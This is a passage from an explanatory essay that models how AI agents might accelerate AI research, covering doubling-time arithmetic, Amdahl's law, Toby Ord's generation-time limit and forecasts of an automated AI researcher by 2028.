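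The first of two good replies is that research takes time to reach a finished model. Agents at OpenAI overtook people in total running time only in June 2026, so a lot of the work behind this autumn's models predates that. If agents have made a big difference since then, it should show in the 2027 models.

The second reply is that progress may be getting harder. If each improvement takes more research than the last, a laboratory has to keep doing more research just to maintain its pace. The agents would then be partly responsible for the models' steady progress, which would have slowed without them. This is quite plausible, but it gives less reason to expect an explosion, because agents would have to get better quickly just to maintain the current pace.

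Nobody can observe what the trend would have been without agents, so the speedup can't be measured directly. A company could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with different limits on agent use, then comparing what the teams had achieved after three months. The experiment would be expensive, and OpenAI's survey suggests that the teams with the tightest limits would be unhappy with them.

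### When each improvement speeds up the next

Better models make better agents, which may produce the next improvement sooner. The speed-up we have so far treated as a fixed number could therefore grow. OpenAI has already used earlier models to monitor the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president cited in 24 Канал's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*.

Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how the term is defined. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* point out that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the development of better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. The economists avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is, and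 whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

A simple model shows what this condition involves. Suppose the models' ability, measured in some sensible way, takes 12 months to double. Each doubling makes research *a* times as fast, because the agents are better. It also makes the next doubling take *b* times as much work, because researchers have used up the easier improvements. The next doubling then takes

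12 × *b*/*a* months.

If *a* is greater than *b*, each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last. If they are equal, ability doubles every 12 months. If *b* is greater, progress slows even though the agents help more every time.

If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on. Each takes 80% as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds 60 months however many there are, and on paper ability becomes infinite within five years.

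Something must stop this acceleration, and Amdahl's law suggests one candidate. If agents can only do 80% of the work, research can never become more than five times as fast, while each doubling keeps getting harder. In our example, the doubling time then falls to about five months before rising again, and after nine doublings it is back above a year.

This acceleration fizzles out, but it would still change a great deal. The nine doublings would multiply ability by 512 in about six years, compared with nearly 21 years without any help from agents. So showing that an intelligence explosion is impossible doesn't show that the next decade will be calm.

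Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines another limit, the time each round of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In our example, ability can become infinite within five years only because later rounds take days, then minutes, then less. Ord shows that this kind of growth is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. But training a large model takes weeks or months, and even a brilliant agent has to wait for the run to finish before the new model can help with the next one.

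Ord accepts that growth could still be fast. He describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at any particular date. For example, every round might take three months, with the first doubling the models' ability, the second multiplying it by four and the third by eight. Growth like this would be worrying even though ability would always be finite.

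The economists consider several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they write in their note that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model would speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which is close to our *a*. They describe their estimates as only a loose first draft, and the paper lists data that companies could publish to improve them.

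OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports contain some of the data the economists would need, but most of it is about the agents' share of the work. To estimate *a*, we would need to know how much faster the same team finds improvements with a new model than with the old one, and to estimate *b*, how much harder those improvements have become to find.

### Forecasts of an automated researcher

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could meet that description while people still chose the research questions and decided how to use the results. Such a system would be closer to level 4 than level 5 on Anthropic's scale, so OpenAI could hit its target without fully automating AI research.

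The target is a company's own goal, but the recent trend makes it more plausible. On tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' rate of unaided success rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, about a 3.6-fold increase in the odds. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the agents would succeed about 92% of the time by March 2028. But these are still tasks that a person thought of and that fit within a working day, and the trend may partly reflect which tasks people chose to delegate.

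Meeting the target also depends on OpenAI continuing the work. The company says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. It had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face.

Kokotajlo's argument from month-long tasks implies an earlier date, sometime in 2027, if METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months. It also assumes that a system that completes half of these tasks can choose which ones are worth doing.

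Patel forecast in November that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's target. If he is right that most AI research consists of problems with checkable answers, *f* could approach 100% quite soon after agents master the coding, and computing power would then be the main limit on the speed-up. But choosing questions may be a separate skill that takes years of slow feedback to learn. In that case, agents could do 95% of the work by 2028 and the pace of research would still depend on the people choosing the questions.
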